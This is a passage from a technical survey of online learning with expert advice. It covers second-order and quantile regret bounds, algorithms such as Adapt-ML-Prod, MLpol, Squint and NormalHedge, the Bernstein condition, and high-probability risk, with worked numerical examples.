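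The gain in this example is smaller than it looks, because 20 differences of at most 1 can't add up to more than 20 anyway. Squaring helps more when the differences are small and frequent. Suppose the losses differ by 0.1 in all 1,000 rounds, sometimes in the learner's favour and sometimes in the expert's. Differences of that size could add up to a regret of 100, but S(k) is only 10, so the second-order bound limits the regret to 9.6. However, the general bound is smaller than the second-order bound whenever S(k) exceeds T/8.

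The learner's total regret also stays small if it trails an expert by a steady amount. Gaillard and colleagues show that the squares in the bound can be replaced by squared deviations from the average instantaneous regret if 4 ln K is added to the bound. If the learner did worse than an expert by exactly the same amount in every round, these deviations would be zero, so its total disadvantage could not exceed 4 ln K.

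The same bound also implies a first-order bound. Let N(k) be expert k's loss minus the learner's, summed over the rounds in which the expert did worse. Since r² is at most |r| when losses lie between 0 and 1, S(k) is at most R(k,T) + 2N(k). Substituting this into the bound and solving for the regret gives a main term of order √(N(k) ln K), plus a term of order ln K. So if the best expert never does worse than the learner, the regret is at most of order ln K. N(k) is never larger than the expert's total loss, so this improves on the usual first-order bound.

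### Tuning the rates without hindsight

The sum S(k) for a fixed expert never falls, so each learning rate can follow its own expert's sum, with no need to guess who will be best. The adaptive version, *Adapt-ML-Prod*, sets

η(k,t) = min{ 1/2, √( ln K / (1 + r(k,1)² + … + r(k,t)²) ) }.

When an expert's learning rate falls, the algorithm must also adjust the weight the expert has already built up. That weight is roughly exp(η × past regret), so the algorithm raises the updated weight to the power η(k,t)/η(k,t−1). This gives roughly the weight the expert would have if the new rate had applied from the start.

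The powers differ between experts, so the total weight no longer stays at 1. A power below one makes a weight smaller than 1 grow slightly. Gaillard and colleagues limit this growth with the inequality x ≤ xᵃ + (a − 1)/e, for x > 0 and a ≥ 1, and find that after T rounds the total weight is at most

1 + (K/2e)(1 + ln(T + 1)).

For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, this is 15.5. Only the logarithm of the total weight enters the regret bound, so the dependence on T becomes ln ln T, which is almost constant. The full bound is

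R(k,T) ≤ (C/√(ln K)) √(1 + S(k)) + 2C,

where C is 3 ln K plus the logarithm of that total weight. Restarting the algorithm whenever one of the K sums doubled would have cost an extra factor of order √(K ln T).

Gaillard and colleagues give a simpler algorithm as well, which they call ML-Poly and which others call *MLpol*. It works directly with cumulative regrets:

p(k,t) is proportional to η(k,t−1) × max{R(k,t−1), 0}, with η(k,t) = 1 / (1 + r(k,1)² + … + r(k,t)²).

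An expert who has done no better than the learner so far gets no weight. If this is true of every expert, the learner can use any weights. Suppose three experts have cumulative regrets of 3, 1 and −2, with sums of squares of 5, 1 and 4. The products are 3/6, 1/2 and 0, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The learner's regret is larger against the first expert than against the second, but the first expert's results have also differed more from the learner's, so the two get equal weight.

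The proof tracks the sum of η(k,t) × max{R(k,t), 0}² over all experts. When we expand the square after a new round, the cross term is proportional to Σₖ p(k,t) r(k,t), which is zero. The tracked sum therefore grows by at most Σₖ η(k,t−1) r(k,t)² per round. For one expert, these terms add up to at most 1 + ln(1 + T) over the whole game, and for K experts to K times as much. Since no single expert's term can exceed the total,

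R(k,T) ≤ √( K (1 + ln(1 + T)) (1 + S(k)) ).

Here K replaces ln K, and ln T replaces ln ln T. The next table gives the numerical bounds, where S(k) is the sum of squared instantaneous regrets against the best expert.

| K | T | S(k) | ML-Prod, tuned with hindsight | Adapt-ML-Prod | MLpol | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 13.6 | 48.5 | 40.8 | 33.9 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20 | 13.6 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 339 |
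| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 96.0 | 230 | 354 | 339 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 136 | 322 | 1,119 | 480 |

Without hindsight, neither algorithm has a useful guarantee in the example with 1,000 rounds. The guarantees become useful when there are many rounds and S(k) stays small. MLpol's bound is competitive for ten experts but poor for 100. These bounds are upper limits on the regret, so the algorithm with the smaller bound may not forecast better on a given data set.

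Later algorithms have reduced the remaining dependence on T. Squint averages over many learning rates instead of tuning one. *A Note on How to Remove the ln ln T Term* (Orabona, 2026) removes the ln ln T term from a version of Squint's bound that no longer depends on the data. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) proves a bound in terms of N(k) that doesn't depend on T. For weights that sum to one, the bound is of order G ln(K+1) + √(G N(k) ln(K+1)), where G is a known limit on the Euclidean length of the vector of losses. For K losses between 0 and 1, that length can be as large as √K, so the dependence on the number of experts may be worse.

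### How the original problem was solved

The bound with the expert's own squared losses remained open for several more years. Chen, Luo and Wei (2021), in *Impossible Tuning Made Possible*, achieved it up to a factor that depends on ln T. Their algorithm guarantees a regret of order

ln(KT) + √(Q(k) ln(KT))

for every expert simultaneously, without knowing any of the Q(k) beforehand.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm also has a separate rate for each expert, but it isn't a version of Prod. After each round, it chooses new weights that have a low loss on that round and stay close to the old weights, where the measure of closeness depends on each expert's rate. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared loss to each expert's loss, and it never lets a weight fall below 1/(KT). There is no formula for the new weights, so the algorithm finds them with a one-dimensional search. Changing the rates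 over time adds a term to the regret bound, as it does in Adapt-ML-Prod. Chen and colleagues cancel this term with a negative one that earlier proofs had usually dropped.

The algorithm can also use a guess m(k,t) of each expert's loss. The sum of squares then contains ℓ(k,t) − m(k,t) in place of the loss, and different guesses lead to different bounds:

| Guess for expert k's next loss | What the bound's sum of squares measures |
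|---|---|
| Zero | The size of the expert's losses |
| The average of the expert's past losses | How much the expert's losses vary around their mean |
| The expert's previous loss | How much the expert's losses change from round to round |
| The learner's own loss, for all experts | The instantaneous regrets, as in Adapt-ML-Prod |
| The loss of one chosen expert, for all experts | The differences from that expert |

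The last two guesses use losses that the learner doesn't know yet. This is allowed because a guess that is the same for every expert has no effect on the weights, which sum to one. With the last guess, the sum of squares for the chosen expert is zero, so the regret against it is only of order ln(KT). A forecaster could use this guess to protect a trusted model while still competing with the others.

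For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, ln(KT) is four times ln K, so the main term doubles. The constants are also large. No learning rate can exceed 1/64, so the starting term (ln K)/η is at least about 147. The result settles what is possible in theory, but its guarantee is weak for a problem of this size. It also requires the learner to see every expert's loss. Chen and colleagues note that the corresponding bound is impossible in the *bandit* problem, where the learner picks one option per round and sees only that option's loss.

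### Competing with a combination

The gradient trick carries these bounds over to the best convex combination. For the square loss, the instantaneous regret in the substitute game is

2 (ŷ(t) − y(t)) (ŷ(t) − x(k,t)),

which is twice the learner's error times the distance between the combined forecast and expert k's. It is small if either of these is small. Because the trick averages these regrets with the weights of the comparator q, experts whom q doesn't use have no influence on the bound, except through ln K.

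Suppose ten experts' forecasts and the outcomes all lie in an interval of width 1. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner's error is 0.3, and the experts given weight by q are 0.4 away from the combined forecast. The substitute regret has magnitude 0.24 in each round, and its squares add up to 57.6. With hindsight tuning, the bound is 2√(57.6 ln 10) = 23.0, compared with 67.9 for exponential weights with the gradient trick. If the forecasts improve and move closer together, the bound falls further.

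### Constant regret on easy data

The results so far hold for arbitrary sequences of losses. Gaillard and colleagues show that the same algorithms do much better when the data are well behaved, even if the learner doesn't know that they are. Suppose the loss vectors are independent from round to round, and one expert, k*, has an expected loss at least α below that of every other expert. Then the expected regret against k* stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The simplest case is when the loss vectors are also identically distributed, with a gap of α between the expected losses of the best and second-best experts.

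The argument needs only a bound of the form R(k*,T) ≤ a√(S(k*) ln K) + b. Let u(t) = 1 − p(k*,t) be the weight on the wrong experts in round t.

1. The learner's expected disadvantage in round t is at least α u(t), because each unit of misplaced weight costs at least α on average.
2. The squared instantaneous regret r(k*,t)² is at most u(t), because the losses differ by at most 1 and the learner differs from k* only through the misplaced weight.
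3. Let U be the expected sum of u(t) over all rounds. Then αU is at most the expected regret, and the expected regret is at most a√(U ln K) + b.

The left side of the last inequality grows in proportion to U, but the right side grows only with the square root of U, so U can't become large. When b is zero, U is at most a² ln K / α², and the expected regret is at most **a² ln K / α**. As the learner settles on the best expert, the sum of squares stops growing, and so does the bound.

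The variance bound has the same consequence, because v(t) is also at most u(t). A bound that uses the expert's own squared losses has it only if the best expert's losses are close to zero.

With ten experts, a gap of 0.1 and a = 2 (the value for hindsight tuning), the limit is 92, which the general bound passes after about 7,400 rounds. With Adapt-ML-Prod's actual constants, the general bound is still smaller than the limit after 100,000 rounds, at 339, but after a million rounds it is 1,073 and the limit is about 600. Adapt-ML-Prod's limit also grows with ln ln T, which Gaillard and colleagues treat as a constant.

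The factor 1/α reflects how hard it is to tell the experts apart. The learner needs roughly (ln K)/α² rounds to distinguish experts whose average losses differ by α, and each round spent on the wrong expert adds about α to the regret. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) credits Mourtada and Gaïffas, and later Ito, with lower bounds that also depend on this gap. It is less essential that the losses be bounded. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* gives an algorithm with regret of order θ ln(KT)/α for independent losses whose mean square is at most θ.

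A learner who always copied the current leader would also do well on such data, but on an unfavourable sequence their regret can grow in proportion to T. A second-order algorithm keeps its worst-case guarantee even then.

### The Bernstein condition

A fixed gap is a strong assumption. With many similar experts, the second-best may be almost as good as the best. Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven (2018), in *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning*, replace the gap with a weaker requirement known as the *Bernstein condition*. Let x(k,t) = ℓ(k,t) − ℓ(k*,t) be the amount by which expert k does worse than the best expert. The condition is that for some constants B and κ, with κ between 0 and 1,

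E[x(k,t)²] ≤ B (E[x(k,t)])^κ

for every expert and every round, where the expectations are conditional on everything that happened before. In words, an expert who is nearly as good as the best on average must also have nearly the same losses. Trouble arises when two experts have almost equal averages but very different losses in individual rounds, because the noise then hides which one is better.

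Koolen and colleagues give an example that covers every value of κ above zero. The best expert always loses 1/2. Each of the other experts has a number δ and loses either 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, with probabilities that make its average loss δ^(2/κ) higher than the best expert's. If δ = 0.1 and κ = 1, the expert loses 0.01 more than the best expert on average, and the squared difference between their losses is also 0.01. When κ = 1/2, the squared difference is the same, but the average difference is only 0.0001, which is much harder to detect.

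To see how the condition affects the regret, note that r(k*,t) is the weighted average of the x(k,t). Squaring is convex and raising to the power κ is concave, so the learner inherits the condition: the expected value of r(k*,t)² is at most B times the expected r(k*,t), raised to the power κ. Summing over T rounds and using concavity again, we get

E[S(k*)] ≤ B T^(1−κ) (E[R(k*,T)])^κ.

If we put this into the second-order bound, leave out its additive constant and solve for the expected regret, the result is

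E[R(k*,T)] ≤ (a² B ln K)^(1/(2−κ)) × T^((1−κ)/(2−κ)).

The bound grows like the usual √T for κ = 0, like T^(1/3) for κ = 1/2, and not at all with T for κ = 1. A gap of α satisfies the condition with κ = 1 and B = 1/α, since x² is at most 1 and E[x] is at least α. The formula then gives a² ln K / α, as before.

Koolen and colleagues prove this rate for Squint with a longer argument, which also shows that the rate holds with high probability. They add that results from statistical learning suggest the rate can't be improved in general. The learner doesn't need to know B or κ.

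The losses needn't be independent either. In another example, the outcomes are binary and the probability of a 1 depends on the last m outcomes. The experts are all the rules that predict the next outcome from those m, so there are 16 experts when m = 2. Many rules agree with the best one in any round, so there is no fixed gap between it and the others. The Bernstein condition still holds with κ = 1, because in each round a rule either makes the best prediction or has a clearly higher expected loss. If every probability is either 0.3 or 0.7, B is 2.5.

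The condition requires the same expert to have the lowest expected loss in every round, whatever has happened before. This is a mild assumption for independent and identically distributed losses, but Koolen and colleagues call it very strong for other data. A set of weather models wouldn't satisfy it if one model were best in winter and another in summer.

### Experts who report their confidence

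Second-order bounds also suit experts who sit out some rounds. Gaillard and colleagues let each expert announce a confidence I(k,t) between 0 and 1 at the start of each round, where 0 means that the expert sits out. At least one expert must take part in every round. The *confidence regret* against expert k is

Σₜ I(k,t) (ℓ̂(t) − ℓ(k,t)),

so a round in which the expert has a confidence of one half counts half as much.

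Any ordinary algorithm can handle such experts, with two changes. The learner multiplies the algorithm's weights by the confidences and rescales them to sum to one. After the outcome, the learner gives the algorithm a modified loss for each expert:

I(k,t) ℓ(k,t) + (1 − I(k,t)) ℓ̂(t).

An expert who sits out therefore receives the learner's loss, which counts neither for nor against it. For example, let the algorithm's weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with confidences of 1, 0 and 0.5. The products are 0.5, 0 and 0.1, which the learner rescales to weights of 0.833, 0 and 0.167. If the two active experts lose 0.2 and 0.8, the learner loses 0.3. The modified losses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.55, and their average under the algorithm's original weights is also 0.3. This average always equals the learner's loss, so the algorithm's ordinary regret on the modified losses is the confidence regret.

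In a second-order bound, each instantaneous regret now comes with a factor I(k,t). The main term becomes

2√( ln K × Σₜ I(k,t)² r(k,t)² )

with hindsight tuning. If one of ten experts is a holiday model that takes part in 30 of 1,000 rounds, this is at most 2√(30 ln 10) = 16.6. The general bound of 33.9 says nothing here, because 30 rounds can't produce a regret of more than 30.

Other types of bound lose this advantage. In a first-order bound, the expert's total modified loss includes the learner's losses from every round in which the expert was inactive, so the bound is again of order √T. The variance bound depends on the other experts' confidences as well as on the holiday model's. Blum and Mansour had earlier obtained a bound of order √(Σₜ I(k,t) ℓ(k,t)) with a different algorithm. If all of an expert's confidences are halved while the losses and weights stay the same, the confidence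 regret and the main term of the second-order bound also halve, but Blum and Mansour's bound falls by only 29%.

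## What changes when many experts are nearly as good as the best?

The ln K term in the earlier bounds comes from having to find one good expert among K. If a large fraction of the experts are good, finding one should be easier, and the term should depend on that fraction rather than on K. Large pools often have many good experts. For example, a forecaster may run one model with hundreds of slightly different parameter settings, and neighbouring settings then give nearly the same forecasts.

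*A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm* (Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu, 2009) made this idea precise with what is now called *quantile regret*. If the K experts are ranked from lowest to highest total loss after T rounds, the ε-quantile regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the expert at position εK, rounded down to a whole number. With 1,000 experts and ε = 0.1, the comparator is the 100th best expert. With ε = 1/K, the comparator is the best expert, which gives ordinary regret.

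The proof for exponential weights needs only one change. The original proof uses the fact that the total weight W(T) is at least the best expert's weight. If εK experts each have a total loss of at most L, then W(T) is at least εK exp(−ηL). Since W(0) = K, the total mix loss is at most L + ln(1/ε)/η, so ln(1/ε) replaces ln K. If 100 of 1,000 experts are good, this term falls from ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the same as when competing with the best of ten experts.

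Under the square loss, ordinary exponential weights achieve this improvement without extra tuning. When all forecasts lie within D of the outcome, the learning rate 1/(2D²) depends on neither K nor ε, so the quantile regret is at most 2D² ln(1/ε) for every ε simultaneously. With D = 1, the bound in the example falls from 13.8 to 4.6.

For other convex losses, and for the gradient trick, the bound is ln(1/ε)/η + ηT/8. The best learning rate is √(8 ln(1/ε)/T), which gives a bound of √(T ln(1/ε)/2). Over 1,000 rounds with losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 33.9 against the 100th best expert and 58.8 against the best. The quantile bound therefore gives the better guarantee on the learner's total loss if the 100th best expert's total loss is less than 24.8 above the best expert's.

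### Adapting to an unknown ε

Nobody knows in advance how many experts will be good. If the learner tunes η for the best of 1,000 experts, the term ηT/8 is half of the general bound, so the guarantee can't fall by more than half, however many good experts there are. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered running about ln K copies of exponential weights with different learning rates, and another copy to combine them. This adds a term of order √(T ln ln K) to the regret and is slow when the pool is large.

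Their own algorithm, *NormalHedge*, has no learning rate to set. Write R₊ for the larger of R and 0. After each round, NormalHedge searches for the number c at which the average of exp(R₊(k)²/(2c)) over all experts equals e, and then sets

p(k) proportional to R₊(k) exp(R₊(k)²/(2c)).

As in MLpol, an expert who has done no better than the learner gets no weight.

The choice of c gives a quantile bound. If the ε-quantile regret is R, a fraction ε of the experts have regret at least R. Their terms contribute at least ε exp(R²/(2c)) to an average that equals e, so R is at most √(2c(1 + ln(1/ε))). The algorithm never uses ε, so the bound holds for every ε. The rest of the proof limits the growth of c, and for large T the regret bound approaches √(3T(1 + ln(1/ε))).

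Chaudhuri and colleagues tested NormalHedge with 126 distinct experts over 32,768 rounds, then duplicated the whole pool several times over. Copying increases K but leaves every fraction ε unchanged, and NormalHedge's regret stayed the same. Exponential weights with a learning rate based on ln K did worse as the number of copies grew if the pool contained several distinct good experts. If it contained only one, the larger learning rate helped because it magnified that expert's small advantage.

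NormalHedge's bound still grows with T when the data are easy. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (Luo and Schapire, 2015) improved on this with a first-order bound, which is small when the expert at position εK has a small loss. Its algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, doesn't need ε as an input either.

### Squint

A second-order quantile bound came from Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*. Where ML-Prod gives each expert one learning rate, their algorithm, *Squint*, averages over all rates between 0 and 1/2. Let R(k) be the regret against expert k so far, and S(k) the sum of its squared instantaneous regrets. Squint's potential is

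Φ = Σₖ π(k) ∫ γ(η) [exp(ηR(k) − η²S(k)) − 1] dη,

where π(k) is the expert's starting weight, normally 1/K, and γ(η) sets how much each learning rate counts. The learner's weights are

p(k) proportional to π(k) ∫ γ(η) η exp(ηR(k) − η²S(k)) dη.

The potential starts at zero, and the proof shows that it never rises:

1. A new round with instantaneous regret r(k) multiplies the exponential for expert k by exp(ηr(k) − η²r(k)²).
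2. This factor is at most 1 + ηr(k), by the same inequality that gave Prod its bound.
3. The potential therefore rises by at most Σₖ π(k) r(k) ∫ γ(η) η exp(ηR(k) − η²S(k)) dη.
4. That sum is proportional to Σₖ p(k) r(k), which is zero.

To see what this implies for the regret, take a group of experts whose starting weights add up to ε, and let R and S be the group's averages of R(k) and S(k). Suppose for the moment that γ puts all its weight on η = R/(2S). Since Φ is at most zero, the exponentials average at most 1 over the pool. By Jensen's inequality, the group contributes at least ε exp(ηR − η²S) = ε exp(R²/(4S)) to this average. Solving for R gives

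**R ≤ 2√(S ln(1/ε))**.

The average regret over the group is at least the regret against its worst member, so this bounds the quantile regret too.

The learner doesn't know R/(2S), so γ has to put enough weight near this value wherever it turns out to be. Koolen and van Erven's preferred choice is γ(η) = 1/η, which gives the same weight to the rates between 0.01 and 0.02 as to those between 0.1 and 0.2. Strictly speaking, this isn't a probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite. But the rule for p(k) contains an extra factor η, which cancels the 1/η and leaves the integral of exp(ηR(k) − η²S(k)) from 0 to 1/2. This integral has a closed form, so Squint takes about as much computation as exponential weights. The full bound is

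R ≤ √(2S) (1 + √(2 ln((½ + ln(T+1))/ε))) + 5 ln(1 + (1 + 2 ln(T+1))/ε),

which depends on T only through ln ln T.

For example, suppose three experts have regrets of 10, 10 and 0, with sums of squares of 20, 100 and 20. The integrals are 1.23, 0.17 and 0.20, and the weights are 0.77, 0.11 and 0.12. The first two experts have beaten the learner by the same amount, but the second expert's lead could easily be noise, so the second expert gets slightly less weight than the third, who has only matched the learner.

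### One variance for the whole pool

Squint's bound contains a different sum of squares for every group of experts. The older variance bound for exponential weights has a single sum, V, weighted by the learner's probabilities. Freund (2016), in *Open Problem*, argued that second-order bounds that sum each expert's squared losses separately are loose. He proposed a different form of bound and conjectured that NormalHedge satisfies it. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, state the question as whether regret of order √(V ln(1/ε)), up to logarithmic factors in T, is achievable for every ε at once.

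They proved that no algorithm can achieve this. Adding a term of order T^α to V doesn't help either, for any α below 1. Their argument starts from a harder problem, in which the learner takes one action per round and sees only that action's loss:

- A cautious expert always recommends action 3, which loses 1/2 − Δ/4 every time.
- Each of k other experts recommends action 1 or action 2 at random. In every round, one of these two actions loses 0 and the other loses 1.
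- Either all k experts have an average loss of 1/2, or a single special expert has an average loss of 1/2 − Δ/2.

Action 3 gives no information about whether a special expert exists. Taking action 1 or 2 reveals how all k experts did, but adds Δ/4 to the learner's loss on average if there is no special expert. Marinov and Zimmert show that a learner must take action 1 or 2 about (ln k)/Δ² times just to detect whether a special expert exists.

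A learner whose regret against the cautious expert is at most A can take only about A/Δ looks. If Δ is slightly below (ln k)/A, that is too few to find the special expert, and the learner's regret against that expert is of order ΔT, or (T ln k)/A. The product of the two regrets must therefore be at least of order T ln k.

Suppose some algorithm had Freund's bound, and that k copies of the cautious expert made up half the pool. With ε = 1/2, the bound against the cautious expert doesn't depend on k, and with ε = 1/(2k), the bound applies to each of the other experts. To run the algorithm in the harder problem, the learner estimates the losses by dividing each loss it sees by the probability of seeing it and counting the rest as zero. These estimates can be very large for experts the learner rarely follows, but those experts have small weights in V, so V stays of order T. Freund's bound would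 then give a regret of order √T against the cautious expert and √(T ln k) against the special one. Their product, T√(ln k), is smaller than the minimum when k is large.

The result matters less for pools of ordinary size. Its central lemma assumes at least e²⁰ experts, or about 485 million. With 1,000 experts and ε = 0.1, replacing ln K with ln(1/ε) in the variance bound would reduce its main term by a factor of only √3.

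### Weighting by curvature

In February 2026, Freund and colleagues showed that the answer to a modified version of the question is yes. They changed NormalHedge slightly and weighted the squared regrets by the curvature of its potential instead of by the learner's probabilities.

The weighting comes from a continuous-time argument, in which each round changes the regrets by a tiny amount. The learner keeps an internal clock τ, which advances only as far as the data require. Each expert has a potential φ(x, τ), where x is the regret against that expert, and Φ is the total over the pool. In each round, the regrets change by r(k) and the clock by Δτ. Expanding Φ to second order gives

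ΔΦ ≈ Σₖ φₓ r(k) + Σₖ φ_τ Δτ + ½ Σₖ φₓₓ r(k)²,

where the subscripts denote derivatives. The learner chooses p(k) proportional to φₓ, so the first sum is proportional to Σₖ p(k) r(k) and vanishes.

The potential should also satisfy the *backward heat equation*, φ_τ = −½ φₓₓ, which keeps the expected potential constant when x follows a Brownian motion whose variance grows at the same rate as the clock. Freund had found in *Second order bounds for online prediction* (2021) that Brownian motion is the adversary's optimal strategy under certain conditions on the derivatives of the value function.

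If we substitute the heat equation into the expansion and require that Φ stay constant, we get

**Δτ = Σₖ q(k) r(k)²**, with q(k) proportional to φₓₓ.

So the clock advances by a weighted average of the squared instantaneous regrets. The curvature φₓₓ determines the weights q, so choosing the potential also fixes q. If V_q is the sum of these averages over all rounds, then in continuous time the clock goes from τ₀ to τ₀ + V_q.

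The modified NormalHedge uses φ(x, τ) = τ^(−1/2) exp(x²/(2τ)) and replaces negative regrets with zero. At the start, the total potential is Kτ₀^(−1/2). At the end, a fraction ε of the experts have regrets of at least R, so εKτ^(−1/2) exp(R²/(2τ)) can't exceed the starting total. This gives

R ≤ √(τ (ln(τ/τ₀) + 2 ln(1/ε))).

The learner's weights p and the curvature weights q differ when, for example, three experts have regrets of 3, 1 and −2 and the clock τ is at 4. Here x is an expert's regret, or 0 if the regret is negative. The p weights are proportional to x exp(x²/(2τ)), which gives 0.89, 0.11 and 0. The q weights are proportional to (1 + x²/τ) exp(x²/(2τ)), which gives 0.81, 0.11 and 0.08. The third expert has no influence on the forecast but still counts in V_q. For exponential weights, p and q are the same.

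### The start-up constant

Real rounds aren't infinitely small, so the higher-order terms in the expansion matter. Freund and colleagues prove that the clock still ends at no more than τ₀ + 2V_q, but only if it starts late enough. Their theorem sets τ₀ to 512e²B² ln K (or to 1 if that is larger), where B is the largest possible difference between two experts' losses in one round. The bound becomes

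R ≤ √((τ₀ + 2V_q)(ln(τ₀ + 2V_q) + 2 ln(1/ε))).

For 100 experts and B = 1, τ₀ is about 17,400, and the bound for ε = 0.1 is 500 even if V_q is zero. The general bound against the *best* of the 100 experts is below 500 for the first 109,000 rounds.

After submitting the paper, Freund and colleagues improved the bound to order √((V_q + ln K) ln(1/ε)), with a proof to follow in the journal version. They also have a lower bound that matches this bound up to constants. Another version of their theorem works for any positive τ₀, but replaces V_q with a quantity that approaches V_q only as the steps become small.

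The proof of the impossibility result doesn't carry over to V_q because it relied on the learner's probabilities to cancel the very large loss estimates for rarely followed experts. The curvature weights can be substantial even for experts the learner never follows, so these estimates can make V_q much larger than V. The additional ln K also blocks the original proof, but adding it alone doesn't make the bound achievable. In October 2026, Haipeng Luo and Mengxiao Zhang told Freund and colleagues of a new construction that rules out √((V + ln K) ln(1/ε)) when V uses the learner's own probabilities. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can keep V_q and drop the ln K.

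V_q is not simply a more generous measure than V. Freund and colleagues compared the two in three artificial examples, each with 201 rounds and just over 100 experts. They also calculated a refined V_q, which leaves out an expert with negative regret until that expert overtakes the learner, and proved that their bound also holds for it.

| Example | V | V_q | Refined V_q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders take turns being right, and 100 neutral experts trail behind | 49.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
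| One expert always loses 0, and 100 others always lose 1 | 0.01 | 198.0 | 0.01 |
| 100 experts repeatedly fall behind the learner and overtake it again | 19.5 | 88.0 | 40.0 |

In the first example, most of the curvature weight is on the neutral experts, whose losses equal the learner's. In the second, the learner follows the leader after one round, but the 100 bad experts keep adding to V_q.

### Luo's variant of Squint

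In *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm*, Luo (March 2026) derived a similar result more briefly. He kept Squint's potential with γ(η) = 1/η, but replaced the separate sums S(k) with one shared sum, which also uses curvature weights. These weights depend on the regrets and the shared sum *after* the current round, so the sum appears in its own definition. A binary search between 0 and 1 finds each round's increment.

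The proof adds one step to Squint's. The potential is convex in the sum of squares, so replacing each expert's own r(k)² with the shared increment changes the potential by at most a first-order term, which is a curvature-weighted sum of the differences between r(k)² and the increment. The increment is chosen to make this sum zero. The regret bound is Squint's with the shared sum in place of S. It needs no start-up constant, and only ln ln T remains.

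In the next table, there are 1,000 experts and 100,000 rounds, losses lie between 0 and 1, and each algorithm's own sum of squares is 1,000.

| Algorithm | Bound against the 100th best expert | Bound against the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, tuned for the best expert | 392 | 588 |
| Exponential weights, tuned for ε = 0.1 | 339 | 679 |
| Squint, and Luo's variant | 211 | 289 |
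| NormalHedge, 2026 version | 646 | 823 |

The equal sums make the table easier to read, but the sums would differ on real data. Luo notes that the bounds for Squint and for his variant are incomparable. In the earlier example with weights of 0.9 for expert A and 0.1 for expert B, the squared regret was smaller than the variance for A and larger for B. If most rounds are like this and the curvature weights equal the learner's, Squint has the smaller bound against A and the variant has the smaller one against B. The two 2026 bounds are also hard to rank, because V_q in each bound depends on that algorithm's own path and potential.

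The variant also covers comparators with unequal weights. Luo points out that the rule can include starting weights π(k), and that for any comparator with weights u(k), ln(1/ε) then becomes Σₖ u(k) ln(u(k)/π(k)). Together with the gradient trick, this gives a regret bound against convex combinations that is smaller when the combination uses many experts. If the starting weights are uniform and the comparator puts equal weight on 100 of 1,000 experts, the sum is again ln 10.

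Bounds may be a poor guide to which algorithm forecasts better, so Freund and colleagues also ran their version of NormalHedge against Squint on a constructed sequence of 60 rounds. For the first 20 rounds, expert 1 has no loss and expert 2 alternates between losses of 0.5 and 0. After that, expert 1 has a loss of 1 in every round and expert 2 has none. Their total losses are equal after round 25, and expert 2 finishes with a much lower total. They compared the algorithms on two pools, one with a single copy of expert 1 and one with 100 copies.

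NormalHedge put all its weight on expert 2 from round 27 on in both pools, and its final regret was below 1. Squint switched later, even with two experts. With 100 copies, expert 1 held 100/101 of the starting weight, so Squint took even longer to switch and had a much larger regret.

This sequence suits NormalHedge well. At any time, all the experts with positive regret have the same regret, so the number of copies hardly matters, and starting the clock at 1 instead of 17,460 makes no difference to the forecasts. The copied expert also turned out to be bad. If expert 2 had been copied instead, the extra starting weight should have helped Squint. A forecaster who knows which experts are copies can avoid the problem by dividing one expert's starting weight among them.

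## Which method reaches the optimal rate with high probability?

A regret bound covers losses the learner has already incurred. A forecaster may also want to know how a combination will do on new data, and how often it will do much worse than the best expert. With random data, exponential weights do well on average but can fail more often than an optimal method. Bernstein Online Aggregation (*BOA*) fixes this by adding a squared term to the weights.

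Suppose the rounds are independent draws from one distribution, and each expert is a fixed rule for turning the available information into a forecast. A rule's *risk* is its expected loss in a new round. After T outcomes, the learner has T + 1 sets of weights, including the initial set. Each set gives a combined rule, and the learner can average these T + 1 rules into one. The averaged rule's *excess risk* is its risk minus the best expert's.

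Under the square loss, exponential weights has regret at most (ln K)/η over T + 1 rounds. In each round, the learner's expected loss equals the risk of its current rule. Because the loss is convex, the average of these rules has risk no greater than their average risk. The averaged rule's excess risk, in expectation over the data, is therefore at most (ln K)/(η(T+1)), and no method can improve on this order.

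### Good on average, but sometimes badly wrong

Although this average is small, Audibert proved in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule* that the excess risk can be of order 1/√T with a probability too large to ignore, even with only two experts.

Let each outcome be +1 with probability 0.505 and −1 with probability 0.495. Expert A always forecasts +1 and expert B always forecasts −1. Their risks are 1.98 and 2.02, so A is slightly better. If p is A's weight averaged over all the rounds, the averaged rule forecasts 2p − 1, and its excess risk is

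4(1 − p)(0.01 − p).

When p = 0.5, the rule forecasts 0 and beats A by 0.98. It does worse than A only if p is below 0.01, and then by at most 0.04.

The learning rate for this range of outcomes is 1/8. If there have been m more −1s than +1s, A's weight is 1/(1 + exp(m/2)), which is below 0.0001 for m = 20. Suppose the difference reaches 20 early on and stays there for 10,000 rounds. A's average weight might then be 0.002, which gives an excess risk of 0.032. The bound on the average excess risk is 0.00055, about 58 times smaller.

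The learner has done nothing wrong by the standard of regret, because B did have the lower total loss. After 10,000 rounds, −1 is still ahead with a probability of about 16%. A lead that lasts almost from the start is rarer, but Audibert shows that if the gap between the experts' risks is of order √(ln T / T), the probability of such a lead falls no faster than some power of T. At that probability, exponential weights have an excess risk of order √(ln T / T), while an optimal method would have one of order (ln T)/T. Vovk's substitution rule has the same problem. Audibert also gives an upper bound of order 1/√T for both methods, so their excess risk can't be much larger than this.

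The average hides these failures because the learner often beats both experts by a wide margin. A learner who had to pick one expert could never have a negative excess risk, so by Markov's inequality its excess risk would be at most ten times the average in at least 90% of cases. Markov's inequality does not apply to a learner who mixes forecasts, because its excess risk can be negative. According to van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, an earlier high-probability result for logistic regression was incorrect for this reason.

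### Cumulative predictive risk

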